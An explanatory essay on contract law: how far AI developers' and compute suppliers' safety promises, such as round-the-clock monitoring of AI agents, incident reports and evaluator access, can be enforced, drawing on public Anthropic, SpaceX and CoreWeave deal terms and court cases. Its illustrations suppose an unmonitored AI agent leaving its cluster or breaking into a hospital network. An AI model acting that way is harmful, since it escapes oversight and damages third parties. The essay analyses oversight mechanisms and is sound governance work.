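# Enforceability of continuing safety obligations in AI developer and compute supplier contracts

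## What is a continuing safety obligation, and what would enforcing it mean?

A continuing obligation is a contractual duty to keep doing something over time, rather than to perform a single act. A tenant's promise to keep a shop open until the lease ends is an old example. A continuing safety obligation is a duty of this kind to do safety work, such as monitoring what AI systems do, reporting incidents, retaining safety staff, or giving outside evaluators access. As of October 2026, there is no known reported judgment enforcing such a promise between AI companies, so most of the relevant law comes by analogy from other trades, including retail leases and building work.

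AI developers, the companies that build AI models, make safety promises in several kinds of contract. They rent computing power from compute suppliers, which provide the chips, data centres or cloud capacity needed to train and run models. They sell businesses and government bodies access to the finished models, usually with an acceptable use policy that sets out what the customer may do with the model. Some also have outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

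The developer's contract with its compute supplier deserves the most attention because the supplier houses the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute suppliers should have legal obligations, including to secure AI systems and keep records, and should act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. The paper is about regulation, but a developer and its supplier can achieve some of the same ends by contract, without waiting for a legislature.

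### A model contract

The following agreement is invented, and real AI supply contracts are longer and messier. A developer rents a cluster of AI chips from a compute supplier for 100 million dollars a month over 36 months, or 3.6 billion dollars in all. The developer makes five promises to the supplier, and the supplier makes one in return:

1. The developer will monitor its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running code) round the clock.
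2. The developer will report any serious incident within 72 hours.
3. The developer will employ at least 20 qualified safety engineers.
4. The developer will not start a training run, the computation that produces a model, above a stated size until an outside evaluator has reported.
5. The developer will give that evaluator access.
6. The supplier will keep the site secure and report intrusions.

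The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and calculates that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing at their recent rate.

Lawyers call the party that owes a duty the promisor and the party it is owed to the promisee. For promises 1 to 5, the developer is the promisor and the supplier is the promisee. For promise 6, the roles are reversed. The evaluator, whose work matters to promises 4 and 5, has not signed anything.

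### Sorting the promises

Some duties end with one act. If the developer had also agreed to send the supplier a copy of its safety policy before the start date, one email would have discharged that promise. One night of monitoring doesn't discharge promise 1, because the developer owes the same work every night for three years. The French Civil Code makes this distinction too. Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker, in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, their English translation for the French Ministry of Justice, call the two types contracts of "instantaneous" and of "successive" performance. Promise 2 falls somewhere between. The developer owes a report only after an incident, and one report is enough, but the duty revives with the next incident.

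A party to a contract can also promise either a result or only an effort. The International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), an intergovernmental body, publishes general principles of contract law, which UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces. Under article 5.1.4, a party that promises a specific result must achieve it, while a party that promises best efforts must try as hard as a reasonable person of the same kind would in the same circumstances. "We will employ 20 safety engineers" promises a result. "We will use best efforts to catch any agent that tries to leave the cluster" promises an effort, so an agent could get out without the promisor breaching the contract.

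Contracts are often unclear about whether a party promised a result or only promised to try. Article 5.1.5, also on UNILEX, lists four factors to consider: how the contract expresses the duty, the price and other terms, how much risk normally attends the result, and how far the other party can influence performance. The risk factor could matter a great deal in AI because, according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A judge or arbitrator who applied these factors to a bare promise that "the agents will cause no harm" would therefore have some reason to read it as a promise to try. The supplier would then have to prove what a reasonable developer does, in an industry whose risk management practices are still at an early stage.

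The last distinction is between promises to do something and promises not to. A 35-year lease of a shop in a Sheffield shopping centre contained both. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided a dispute over it in 1997. According to Estates Gazette's report of *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, the tenant promised not to use the premises as anything other than a food store, and also promised to keep them open during the usual trading hours. When it closed its loss-making supermarket in May 1995, it broke the promise to stay open but not the promise about use, because an empty unit is not being used as anything.

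In the model contract, promise 4 is the promise not to act, which lawyers call a negative covenant. The developer can keep it by doing nothing, whereas keeping promise 1 means paying wages every day. Under German law, a promisee can claim both kinds of performance, since the performance due under section 241 of the Civil Code "may also consist in forbearance" (Gloeckner, *Excerpt of the German Civil Code*, 2021).

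The six promises sort roughly as follows, though a lawyer could contest several of the cells.

| Promise | One act or continuing | Result or effort | Do or refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring of agents | Continuing | Result as to hours covered, effort as to what the monitors catch | Do |
| 2. Incident report in 72 hours | One act per incident | Result | Do |
| 3. Twenty safety engineers | Continuing | Result | Do |
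| 4. No large run before the evaluator reports | Continuing, until the report arrives | Result | Refrain |
| 5. Access for the evaluator | Continuing | Result | Do |
| 6. Site security, intrusion reports | Continuing | Effort for security, result for reports | Do |

English judges also use the word "result" in a different sense. In the Sheffield case Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading opinion, distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result, such as a finished building, which a court can inspect once. Promise 3 requires a result in UNIDROIT's sense, because having only 19 engineers is a breach however hard the developer tried to recruit. In Lord Hoffmann's sense it looks more like an activity, because the developer has to keep the posts filled for three years and a court might have to check more than once.

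### What a court can do after a breach

The ordinary remedy in England and the United States is damages, a sum of money meant to put the promisee where it would have been if the promisor had performed. If the developer stops monitoring and the supplier reasonably pays a security firm 2 million dollars a month to do the work instead, the supplier can claim that amount as its loss.

A court can also order the developer to resume monitoring, a remedy called specific performance. In English law, according to a revision chapter from Oxford University Press, damages are available as of right, but specific performance is at the court's discretion, and a party that disobeys the order is in contempt of court. Lord Hoffmann described punishment for contempt as "quasi-criminal", and a judge can impose a fine or, for individuals, prison.

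An injunction usually forbids something. The supplier might ask for one if it learned that the developer was about to start a large training run without an evaluator's report. Judges can also grant a "mandatory" injunction, which requires action and is much like specific performance. The American rules are in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law completed in 1979 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and teachers. The Restatements are not binding precedent, but judges often look to them for guidance, as University of Iowa's *Introduction to Contract Law* explains. Section 357, in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*, allows a court to act against a party that "has committed or is threatening to commit" a breach, so the supplier would not have to wait for the run to begin.

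Finally, a court can declare what the contract requires without ordering anyone to do anything. For example, if one of the developer's agents got onto the public internet for ten minutes and did no damage, the two companies might disagree about whether that was a "serious incident" under promise 2. A declaration would settle what the term means. The developer would not be in contempt if it ignored the declaration, but it would have a hard time defending a later claim for damages.

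The word "enforceable" can therefore mislead. A lawyer who calls promise 1 enforceable may mean only that a court would find a breach and award some money, possibly very little. A non-lawyer would probably take it to mean that the monitoring will continue. Only a court order to perform aims directly at that result, though pressure outside court, such as the supplier's threat to suspend service, could also achieve it by deterring the developer from stopping.

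How readily a promisee can get an order for performance depends partly on the legal tradition. In the Sheffield case, Lord Hoffmann traced the English starting point to a historical division between courts. The common-law courts awarded damages, and by the nineteenth century the separate Court of Chancery ordered performance only where the common-law remedies were inadequate. (He allowed that the actual history may be messier.) American law keeps the same test, and under section 359 of the Restatement a court will not order performance if damages would adequately protect the promisee. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition, which descends from Roman law and covers much of continental Europe, start from the idea that an obligation is a right to performance and that money is the substitute. Under article 1221 of the French code, a promisee that has given notice can seek performance unless it is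 impossible, or unless its cost to a promisor in good faith is manifestly out of proportion to the promisee's interest in it. Lord Hoffmann suspected that the practical gap was smaller than this suggests, though he said he had not investigated the civilian systems. He seems to have been right about Germany, where damages are the rule in practice, according to Wolfgang Wurmnest's contract chapter in Zekoll and Wagner's *Introduction to German Law* (2019). A promisee that can buy the service elsewhere rarely sues for performance. If it does sue and win, and somebody else could do the work, it can have the work done at the promisor's expense. No German court will use fines or prison to compel a service that the promisor has to give in person. The traditions still differ in who has to make the argument, since a developer in Paris would have to show why it should not perform, while a supplier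 in London or New York would have to show why money is not enough.

### Why safety is an awkward case

The breach in Sheffield was obvious. The landlord wrote to protest more than three weeks before the supermarket closed. The closure also harmed the landlord directly, because the supermarket drew customers to the landlord's centre of about 25 shops.

Now suppose that eight months into the model contract the developer quietly drops the night shift from its monitoring team. Nothing changes in the supplier's data centre. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that much of this never leaves the company. The supplier is better placed than most outsiders to find out, but it may have deliberately limited what it can see. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*,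 describes how compute suppliers use encryption and promise their users confidentiality. The supplier can still see something closer to billing data, meaning how many chips the customer used and for how long. That should help with promise 4, because a very large training run needs many chips for a long time, although the data won't show a run on somebody else's cluster. It helps very little with promises 1 and 3.

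Even if the supplier finds out, it may have lost nothing, because most lapses in monitoring do no harm and the developer still pays its rent. Suppose, for illustration, that the night shift costs 1 million dollars a month, and that without it there is a one in a thousand chance each month of an incident that costs outsiders 5 billion dollars. Dropping the shift then causes an expected 5 million dollars of harm a month, five times the saving, but it still benefits a developer that expects to pay for little of the damage. In 999 months out of 1,000, the supplier would have almost no loss to claim for.

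In the remaining month, most of the loss would fall on people with no contract at all, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an unwatched agent had broken into. Contract law offers them little help. Article 1199 of the French code, for instance, bars third parties from claiming performance, subject to exceptions. They might sue under tort law, but Bengio and colleagues think it unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. They describe a general market failure in which companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

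The supplier has some reason to enforce the obligation. An agent that attacks other companies from its data centre could expose it to lawsuits and investigations, and an intruder who steals one customer's model will worry all the others. But the supplier would bear only a fraction of the possible harm, and it collects 100 million dollars a month from the company it would have to sue.

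## What do the AI supply contracts that are publicly known say about safety?

Most of what is publicly known about AI supply contracts comes from public companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sometimes a company files the contract itself with parts redacted, and sometimes it files only a summary, which tends to cover the contract's price, its length and how the parties can end it. Executives also describe their contracts on social media. The best-known safety term in the industry comes from one such post, and it is doubtful that any written contract contains it.

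### SpaceX's claim that it can take back its chips

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk had merged his own AI company, xAI, into SpaceX, so Anthropic's supplier was also a competitor. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that Musk had claimed on X a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models took "actions that harm humanity". She added that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. NDTV, in *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026), called the alleged term the "Humanity Clause" and wrote that Musk could evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat".

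The terms that SpaceX filed two weeks later were more ordinary. Under its registration statement of 20 May, the document a company files before it sells shares, Anthropic would pay 1.25 billion dollars a month through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 28 May Musk instead called the deal a 180-day lease, and Reuters pointed out that the filing did not mention a six-month lease. SpaceX's final prospectus in June partly explains the difference. In that version neither party could give notice during the first three months, so with the 90 days' notice, the soonest either could have left was after about 180 days.

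The SEC's staff asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX replied that it did not have to. Under SEC rules, a company can keep an ordinary business contract private unless it falls into one of four categories, including contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX argued that it could easily rent the chips to somebody else, and that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences" could not create such dependence. Safety terms make no difference to this test, but an easy exit helps a company argue that it can keep the contract private.

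The parties then amended the deal several times. Anthropic described the new terms in a registration statement on 26 October, before its own stock market listing, and kept them in an amended version on 10 November, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

| Filing | Monthly fee | Total | When a party may first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | No initial period mentioned |
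| SpaceX, 12 June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $43.75 to $46.25 billion, by calculation | After three months |
| Anthropic, 26 October and 10 November 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

The first total is Bloomberg's estimate in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and Cape Fear Advisors calculated the second. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* pointed out that the third is a maximum, not guaranteed revenue, since either side may leave long before 2029. The earliest end dates depend on when in January and March the initial periods end. Cape Fear Advisors gives early April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae, counting from the last day of each month, gives late April and late June.

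None of the filed terms quoted in these reports gives SpaceX a right to reclaim the chips because of harm to humanity. Such a right could still be in the agreements, which SpaceX argued it could keep private, or in a side letter. Musk may instead have been describing the ordinary 90-day exit in grander language. This is only a guess, but it fits two of his later remarks, neither of which was about safety. In the same exchange on 28 May, he wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce. In November, after an unconfirmed report that Anthropic would let the deal end in mid-2027, he said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae.

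The question matters less from early 2027, when SpaceX will be able to leave for any reason. A real reclaim right would let SpaceX act at once instead of waiting 90 days, including during the months when neither side can cancel. But to use it, SpaceX might have to show that Claude had harmed "humanity", which is hard to prove about any single incident.

The 90-day exit is a strong but blunt safety tool because SpaceX could use it for any reason. SpaceX could exit if Anthropic stopped monitoring its agents, but also if another customer offered more money or Musk wanted the chips for Grok, his own model. Anthropic could not prevent this by proving that its safety work was excellent. A fund manager whom Roytburg interviewed thought the provision mattered less than who was running it.

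### Customers that cannot leave

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel these contracts unless a serious breach goes uncorrected.

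The most detailed public account is of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. The Indian business newspaper Mint reports that Anthropic must spend its 110 billion dollars by April 2036 and that a "true-up" provision requires it to pay any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only 90 billion dollars' worth of services, for example, it would owe Amazon the other 20 billion and get nothing for it. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning one serious enough to let Anthropic end the contract.

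A customer that agrees to this gives up the threat to leave, which is often the easiest way to make a supplier keep its safety commitments. Suppose a supplier cuts its security patrols and becomes slow to report intrusions, but does nothing that clearly amounts to a material breach. Under terms like SpaceX's, once the initial period is over, the customer can give notice and stop paying three months later, which gives the supplier a reason to restore the patrols. Under terms like Amazon's, a customer that moves 20 billion dollars of work to a safer site has to pay both suppliers for it, so the old supplier has little reason to fear that the customer will leave.

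In the model contract, a developer that wanted to leave after eight months would have 28 months of rent remaining, or 2.8 billion dollars. If it had no right to cancel, it could act on a complaint about promise 6, the supplier's promise of site security, only by proving its case in court or persuading the supplier. A lot would then depend on how the contract defined a material breach, and the reports on Anthropic's filing do not give a definition.

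However, in the amended filing analysed in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic said that it took delivery of 5.0 billion dollars of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer that wants to be able to leave an unsafe supplier should therefore expect to pay more for chips. Developers buy short-term capacity for many other reasons, chiefly that demand exceeds their long-term supply, so the price difference doesn't measure what anyone would pay for safety alone.

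Suppliers have reasons not to press developers too hard on safety. Amazon has invested 13 billion dollars in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another 20 billion, according to Mint. It has no voting shares or board seat, so it can't press for better safety work as a director would. Anthropic also made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off over a safety lapse would probably lose sales.

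Anthropic's customers have more leverage over Anthropic than Anthropic has over Amazon. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A bank that disliked Anthropic's incident reporting could buy from another developer. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto non-cancellable multi-year deals, with minimum spending in return for lower prices. A customer that accepts such a deal gives up some of its leverage, as Anthropic did with Amazon.

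### The OpenAI and CoreWeave agreement

The best public source for the wording of safety duties is a contract between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which the two chief executives signed on 7 and 8 May 2025, sets the general terms under New York law, and separate order forms set the quantities and prices. In September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its deals with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion.

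The most detailed safety duties in the contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI are CoreWeave's duties to keep the site and its systems secure. CoreWeave must keep safeguards at least as rigorous as those it uses for its own data, and must keep up with recognised industry standards for cloud companies. It must monitor its systems for break-ins and suspicious activity. If it discovers a security incident, it must tell OpenAI without undue delay, preserve the evidence and put in place a plan to prevent a recurrence. It must also devote "sufficient resources, including personnel" to the service at all times. Promise 3 in the model contract is also a continuing staffing obligation, but a judge can check whether there are 20 engineers much more easily than decide how many are sufficient.

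OpenAI promises less. It must obey the law and CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, and take "commercially reasonable and appropriate" steps to keep intruders out of its account and its part of the system.

OpenAI also has a duty to report incidents, with the same 72-hour limit as promise 2, but it covers much less. The parties defined a security incident as, roughly, unauthorised access to the other side's confidential information or to certain subcontractors' facilities. If the unwatched agent in the earlier example broke into the hospital's network while running on CoreWeave's chips, but didn't access CoreWeave's confidential information or those facilities, OpenAI would have no duty under this clause to report it. The clause also mixes the two kinds of promise that UNIDROIT distinguishes, since OpenAI promises only reasonable efforts to give notice promptly but "in no event more than 72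 hours".

OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it learns that it is reasonably likely to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. The published text does not require a similar warning about a model that has done badly in safety tests.

CoreWeave would have trouble finding out for itself how OpenAI uses the chips. It may not look at the data that OpenAI stores or processes on them unless the law requires it to, and it may collect only statistics on things like uptime, capacity use and security events. Neither company has a right to audit the other under the contract's main text, although CoreWeave must answer reasonable requests for information about its security standards.

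### When CoreWeave may switch the service off

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only when a law enforcement order, subpoena, injunction or binding regulatory demand requires it, during maintenance both sides have agreed to, in an emergency beyond CoreWeave's control, or when OpenAI has not paid an undisputed bill. The security standards also let OpenAI request a suspension. If CoreWeave receives an order or demand, it must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it. If OpenAI wants to challenge a court or law enforcement order, CoreWeave must cooperate with its reasonable requests.

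CoreWeave can cut OpenAI off for not paying, but not for misusing the chips. Under Section 9(c), if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" the agreement. Its "sole remedy" is an indemnity, meaning that OpenAI covers CoreWeave's costs when somebody else brings a claim against CoreWeave. The acceptable use policy is also missing from Section 3(a)'s list of documents whose material violation by either party counts as a material breach of the whole agreement, although the contract names the policy in the sentence before the list.

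Suppose the hospital attack happened under this contract and was unlawful. CoreWeave could not suspend the service until a judge or regulator ordered it to, and it could not end the contract because of the attack. If the hospital sued CoreWeave, OpenAI would have to pay for the defence and any damages, with no upper limit. If nobody sued CoreWeave, it would have no remedy for the misuse, however reckless OpenAI had been. Read literally, the words "sole remedy" would also stop CoreWeave from asking a court for an injunction requiring OpenAI to follow the policy.

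CoreWeave could reply that Section 9(c) also preserves each party's right to terminate the agreement in accordance with its terms, and that the attack breached some other duty as well. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's duty to secure its own environment, but that duty is mainly about keeping intruders out, so it applies poorly to an attack by OpenAI's own agent.

CoreWeave has therefore given up in writing more or less the power that Musk says he kept, so the company best placed to stop an attack quickly has promised not to. The contract gives no reason, but OpenAI probably insisted because it depends on its supplier's chips for its main product. A customer in that position does not want the supplier deciding whether it has broken an acceptable use policy, particularly when the supplier might be able to rent the same chips to somebody else for more.

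OpenAI has one financial reason to avoid breaching the contract. It normally pays nothing for service it doesn't receive during a suspension, but if its own breach is the only cause of the order or regulatory demand behind the suspension, it must keep paying for chips it cannot use. On a contract worth billions, that could cost more than a modest award of damages.

For other material breaches, such as a serious failure by CoreWeave to keep the site secure, either party may end the agreement if the breach is still uncorrected after a notice period. After termination, CoreWeave must keep providing the service through a transition period, which generally applies regardless of who ended the agreement or why.

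### What follows a breach

CoreWeave's other contracts also refer to an acceptable use policy. Its master agreement with Meta includes one as an exhibit, alongside security standards and service levels. Under its public *Terms of Service*, a prohibited-use policy applies as soon as a customer opens an account. The terms for CoreWeave's ARENA service make the customer responsible for all activity under its accounts, authorised or not. The policy that applies to OpenAI is a form attached to the signed agreement, so CoreWeave probably cannot tighten it by changing its website.

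The table below sets out the duties in the OpenAI agreement, with the SpaceX claim added for comparison.

| Duty | Who owes it | How specific it is | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the site and systems secure, and monitor them | CoreWeave | Moderately, by reference to industry standards and an exhibit | Damages, usually up to a special cap; termination if material and uncorrected |
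| Report security incidents to the customer | CoreWeave | Has a time limit, but CoreWeave blacked it out | Damages, usually capped; termination if material and uncorrected |
| Provide enough staff for the service | CoreWeave | Vague ("sufficient") | Damages, usually capped; termination if material and uncorrected |
| Keep intruders out of the customer's accounts and systems | OpenAI | Vague ("commercially reasonable") | Damages, usually up to a special cap; termination if material and uncorrected |
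| Report security incidents to the supplier | OpenAI | 72 hours, for a narrow class of incident | Damages, usually capped; termination if material and uncorrected |
| Use the service lawfully and within the acceptable use policy | OpenAI | Unknown, because the policy is in an unpublished exhibit | Uncapped cover for claims by outsiders; no suspension or termination by CoreWeave |
| Monitor AI agents, employ safety staff, admit outside evaluators | Nobody, in the published text | None | None |
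| Avoid "actions that harm humanity" | Anthropic, according to Musk | Very vague | SpaceX takes back the chips, according to Musk |

Promises 1, 3 and 5 of the model contract (covered in the seventh row) and promise 4, on large training runs, have no counterpart in the published text. The closest match is promise 6, which the supplier owes.

The caps in the last column limit how much one party can recover from the other. The agreement has a general cap and a separate one for breaches of security duties, which is presumably higher because a separate figure would otherwise have little point. Neither applies to wilful misconduct or gross negligence. CoreWeave blacked out both amounts.

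It also blacked out the length of the notice period for fixing a breach, the minimum length of the transition period and most of the wording of OpenAI's indemnity. SEC rules allow a company to omit information that it decides is not material and normally keeps private. The filing names the exhibits but does not reproduce them, including the acceptable use policy and the security standards, where one would expect to find specific safety duties. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI promised CoreWeave, for example, never to run agents that attack other companies' computers, or whether CoreWeave allows OpenAI's auditors into its buildings. They also cannot tell whether the cap on liability for a security breach is large enough to worry either company.

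OpenAI and CoreWeave agreed to keep the existence and terms of their agreement confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it, though OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. The public accounts of the SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft deals mostly cover money and dates because Anthropic and SpaceX wrote them for prospective investors. Those investors might care a lot about a 90-day exit and very little about who monitors the AI agents overnight, so a prospectus that mentions no safety terms is weak evidence that the contract has none.

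## How must a safety duty be worded before a court can enforce it?

CoreWeave's promise of "sufficient" staff doesn't include a number that a judge could check. American courts treat this as a question of certainty, and they require more certainty to order a company to perform than to award damages against it.

### Certain enough for damages, or for an order

Under section 33 of the Restatement, reproduced in an NYU Law course outline, contract terms are reasonably certain if a court can use them to tell whether a party has breached and to choose an appropriate remedy. The parties can leave many terms open, even the price, and a court can fill the gaps from their dealings with each other, from trade customs, or by implying a term such as reasonableness. The California Supreme Court has explained that the law "leans against the destruction of contracts because of uncertainty".

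Section 362 is stricter about orders. According to the text on Open Casebook, a court will not grant specific performance or an injunction unless the terms are "sufficiently certain to provide a basis for an appropriate order". Suppose promise 3 of the model contract required only "adequate" safety staff, and the developer cut its team from 20 engineers to one. One person can't watch thousands of agents round the clock, so a judge could find a breach without deciding how many engineers would have been adequate, and could award the supplier damages for any loss it proved. But if the judge ordered the developer to employ adequate staff, the developer would not know whether hiring eight engineers would satisfy the order or put it in contempt of court. An older treatise, excerpted in Chest of Books' *Uncertainty In Equity And At Law*, also concludes that a contract may be definite enough for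 damages but too indefinite for an order.

Promises to agree on something later are especially weak. In *Offerman v. Granada LLC* (2017), an Arizona case, a tenant had an option to buy the property he rented. An appraiser acceptable to both sides would set the price, and the parties would agree on the other terms later. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Specific Performance of an Option Contract to Purchase Real Property is Barred*, the landlord ignored the tenant's request to name an appraiser and demanded $350,000, while the tenant's appraisal was $240,000. The trial judge ordered a sale and held a second hearing to fill in the missing terms. The appeal court held that a judge may not order performance when the parties never agreed on material terms. Promise 4 of the model contract would have the same problem if it referred to "an outside evaluator acceptable to both parties, on terms to be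 agreed". The developer could refuse every candidate, and the supplier could not count on a court to pick one.

Courts can fill in minor details. For example, if a contract gives no date for performance, the court can set a reasonable time, according to Chest of Books' *The Contract Must Be Certain*. But the claimant's own duties must also be clear, because an order has to provide for both sides' performance. An opinion published by New Jersey Courts likewise requires reasonable certainty about "the duties of each party and the conditions under which performance is due". A supplier that wants a court to order monitoring should therefore write down its own duties, such as which network records it will pass to the developer's monitors.

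### Promises to try

The leading recent American case on efforts clauses is about surgical robots. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a robotics start-up, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion more if the business met ten targets. Eight of the targets required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J would control the robots after the sale, so the sellers wanted a promise that it would try to meet the targets.

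The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate cases, considered efforts clauses in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024). Vice Chancellor Lori Will noted that lawyers who draft contracts rank these clauses from "good faith efforts" at the bottom to "best efforts" at the top, but that courts have not agreed that the labels create different standards. Delaware courts treat clauses containing the word "reasonable" as largely interchangeable, and have read "commercially reasonable efforts" as a duty to take all reasonable steps towards the goal. A supplier may therefore gain nothing by bargaining to replace "reasonable efforts" with "reasonable best efforts".

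It matters more whether a clause measures the promisor against similar companies (an outward-facing clause) or against its own usual practice (an inward-facing clause). Outward-facing clauses generally favour the promisee, but the promisee has to find companies to compare. In an earlier Delaware case, *Neurvana*, the court dismissed a claim because the complaint did not identify any. Finding them would be difficult in AI, since few companies train leading models and much of their safety work never becomes public.

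Auris's owners proposed an outward-facing clause, which would have judged J&J by industry standards. J&J offered its own standards instead, assuring them that these were higher. The owners accepted, but added that J&J must follow its "usual practice" for a "priority medical device". J&J could take ten factors into account, including safety, competition and expected profit. It could not base decisions on the cost of the extra payments it might owe the owners.

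Within weeks of taking over, J&J made Auris's iPlatform robot compete against Verb, its own struggling robot. Auris diverted more than 80 people to 25 days of laboratory tests and patched its software to get through the contest, and work towards the FDA targets stopped. iPlatform won, so J&J added Verb's hardware and staff to it, knowing this would cause delay. J&J argued that the contract let it run the robots in the interests of its whole robotics business. Will disagreed and held that the contest alone was a breach. She compared iPlatform with Velys, an orthopaedic robot that J&J had named as a comparable priority device. J&J had given the Velys team cash incentives for quick clearance and had never made Velys compete for survival or merged it with another programme.

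J&J had cut back parts of the programme for Monarch, Auris's other robot, while favouring other programmes, but Will found no breach. An efforts clause therefore leaves the promisor some room to move resources, even when the clause refers to a priority.

Vice Chancellor Will awarded just over 1 billion dollars. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld her finding on the efforts clause in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), in an opinion by Justice LeGrow. The word "priority" meant that J&J could not demote the targets whenever profit or competition gave it a reason to. The court also upheld a finding of fraud, but it reversed Will's ruling on the first iPlatform target. That target required 510(k) clearance from the FDA, which the agency had stopped offering for robots like this one. Will had held that an implied duty of good faith required J&J to pursue the FDA's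 alternative route. The Supreme Court refused to imply that duty because the parties could have foreseen the change and had allocated the risk of it in the contract.

About 300 million dollars of the award depended on the reversed part (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*). The final judgment was for about 811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the winning law firm. That is roughly 100 million more than the award minus the 300 million, probably because interest had kept accruing.

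A supplier could borrow two terms from this contract. One would require the developer to commit resources to monitoring agents as it does to its highest-priority product, and the other would bar it from cutting monitoring to speed up a release. The reversal shows a risk in promise 4. If the contract names one evaluator or test and that evaluator closes or the test becomes useless, a court may decide that the parties should have foreseen this. The contract should therefore specify who chooses the replacement.

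The bigger drawback is delay. The sellers sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment more than five years later, after a ten-day trial with 32 witnesses and 6,209 joint exhibits. A dispute that long would outlast the model contract's 36-month term.

### Promising to follow one's own safety policy

A supplier might avoid drafting safety terms by having the developer promise to follow its own published safety policy, but the developer can rewrite that policy.

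Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework", shows how much a voluntary safety commitment can change. The original version committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 24 February 2026 onwards.

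Suppose a developer with this policy had signed the model contract on 1 January 2026 and promised to comply with the policy "as amended from time to time". The pause pledge would have protected the supplier for less than eight weeks. The supplier could argue that the developer had to use its power to amend in good faith. Delaware courts can imply such a limit when one party uses its discretion to defeat the overarching purpose of a deal. But the *Fortis* appeal shows that this doctrine is narrow, because a court won't imply protections that the parties could easily have written themselves. After February 2026, it would be hard to claim that a developer weakening its safety policy was unforeseeable.

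The solution is to attach a dated copy:

> The Developer will comply with version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, attached as Exhibit B. Later versions may add to the duties in Exhibit B but do not remove or reduce any of them without the Supplier's written consent.

The second sentence lets the policy improve without letting it weaken. It applies to each duty separately because the parties could argue at length about whether a new version was stricter as a whole. Version 3.0, for example, dropped the pause but has detailed sections on risk reports and external review. Anthropic keeps its earlier versions online, many with the changes marked, so a dated text is easy to get. The supplier should still read it closely, because companies write these policies for the public, and a sentence about what a company hopes or expects to do won't become a duty just because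 it is attached to a contract.

### OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

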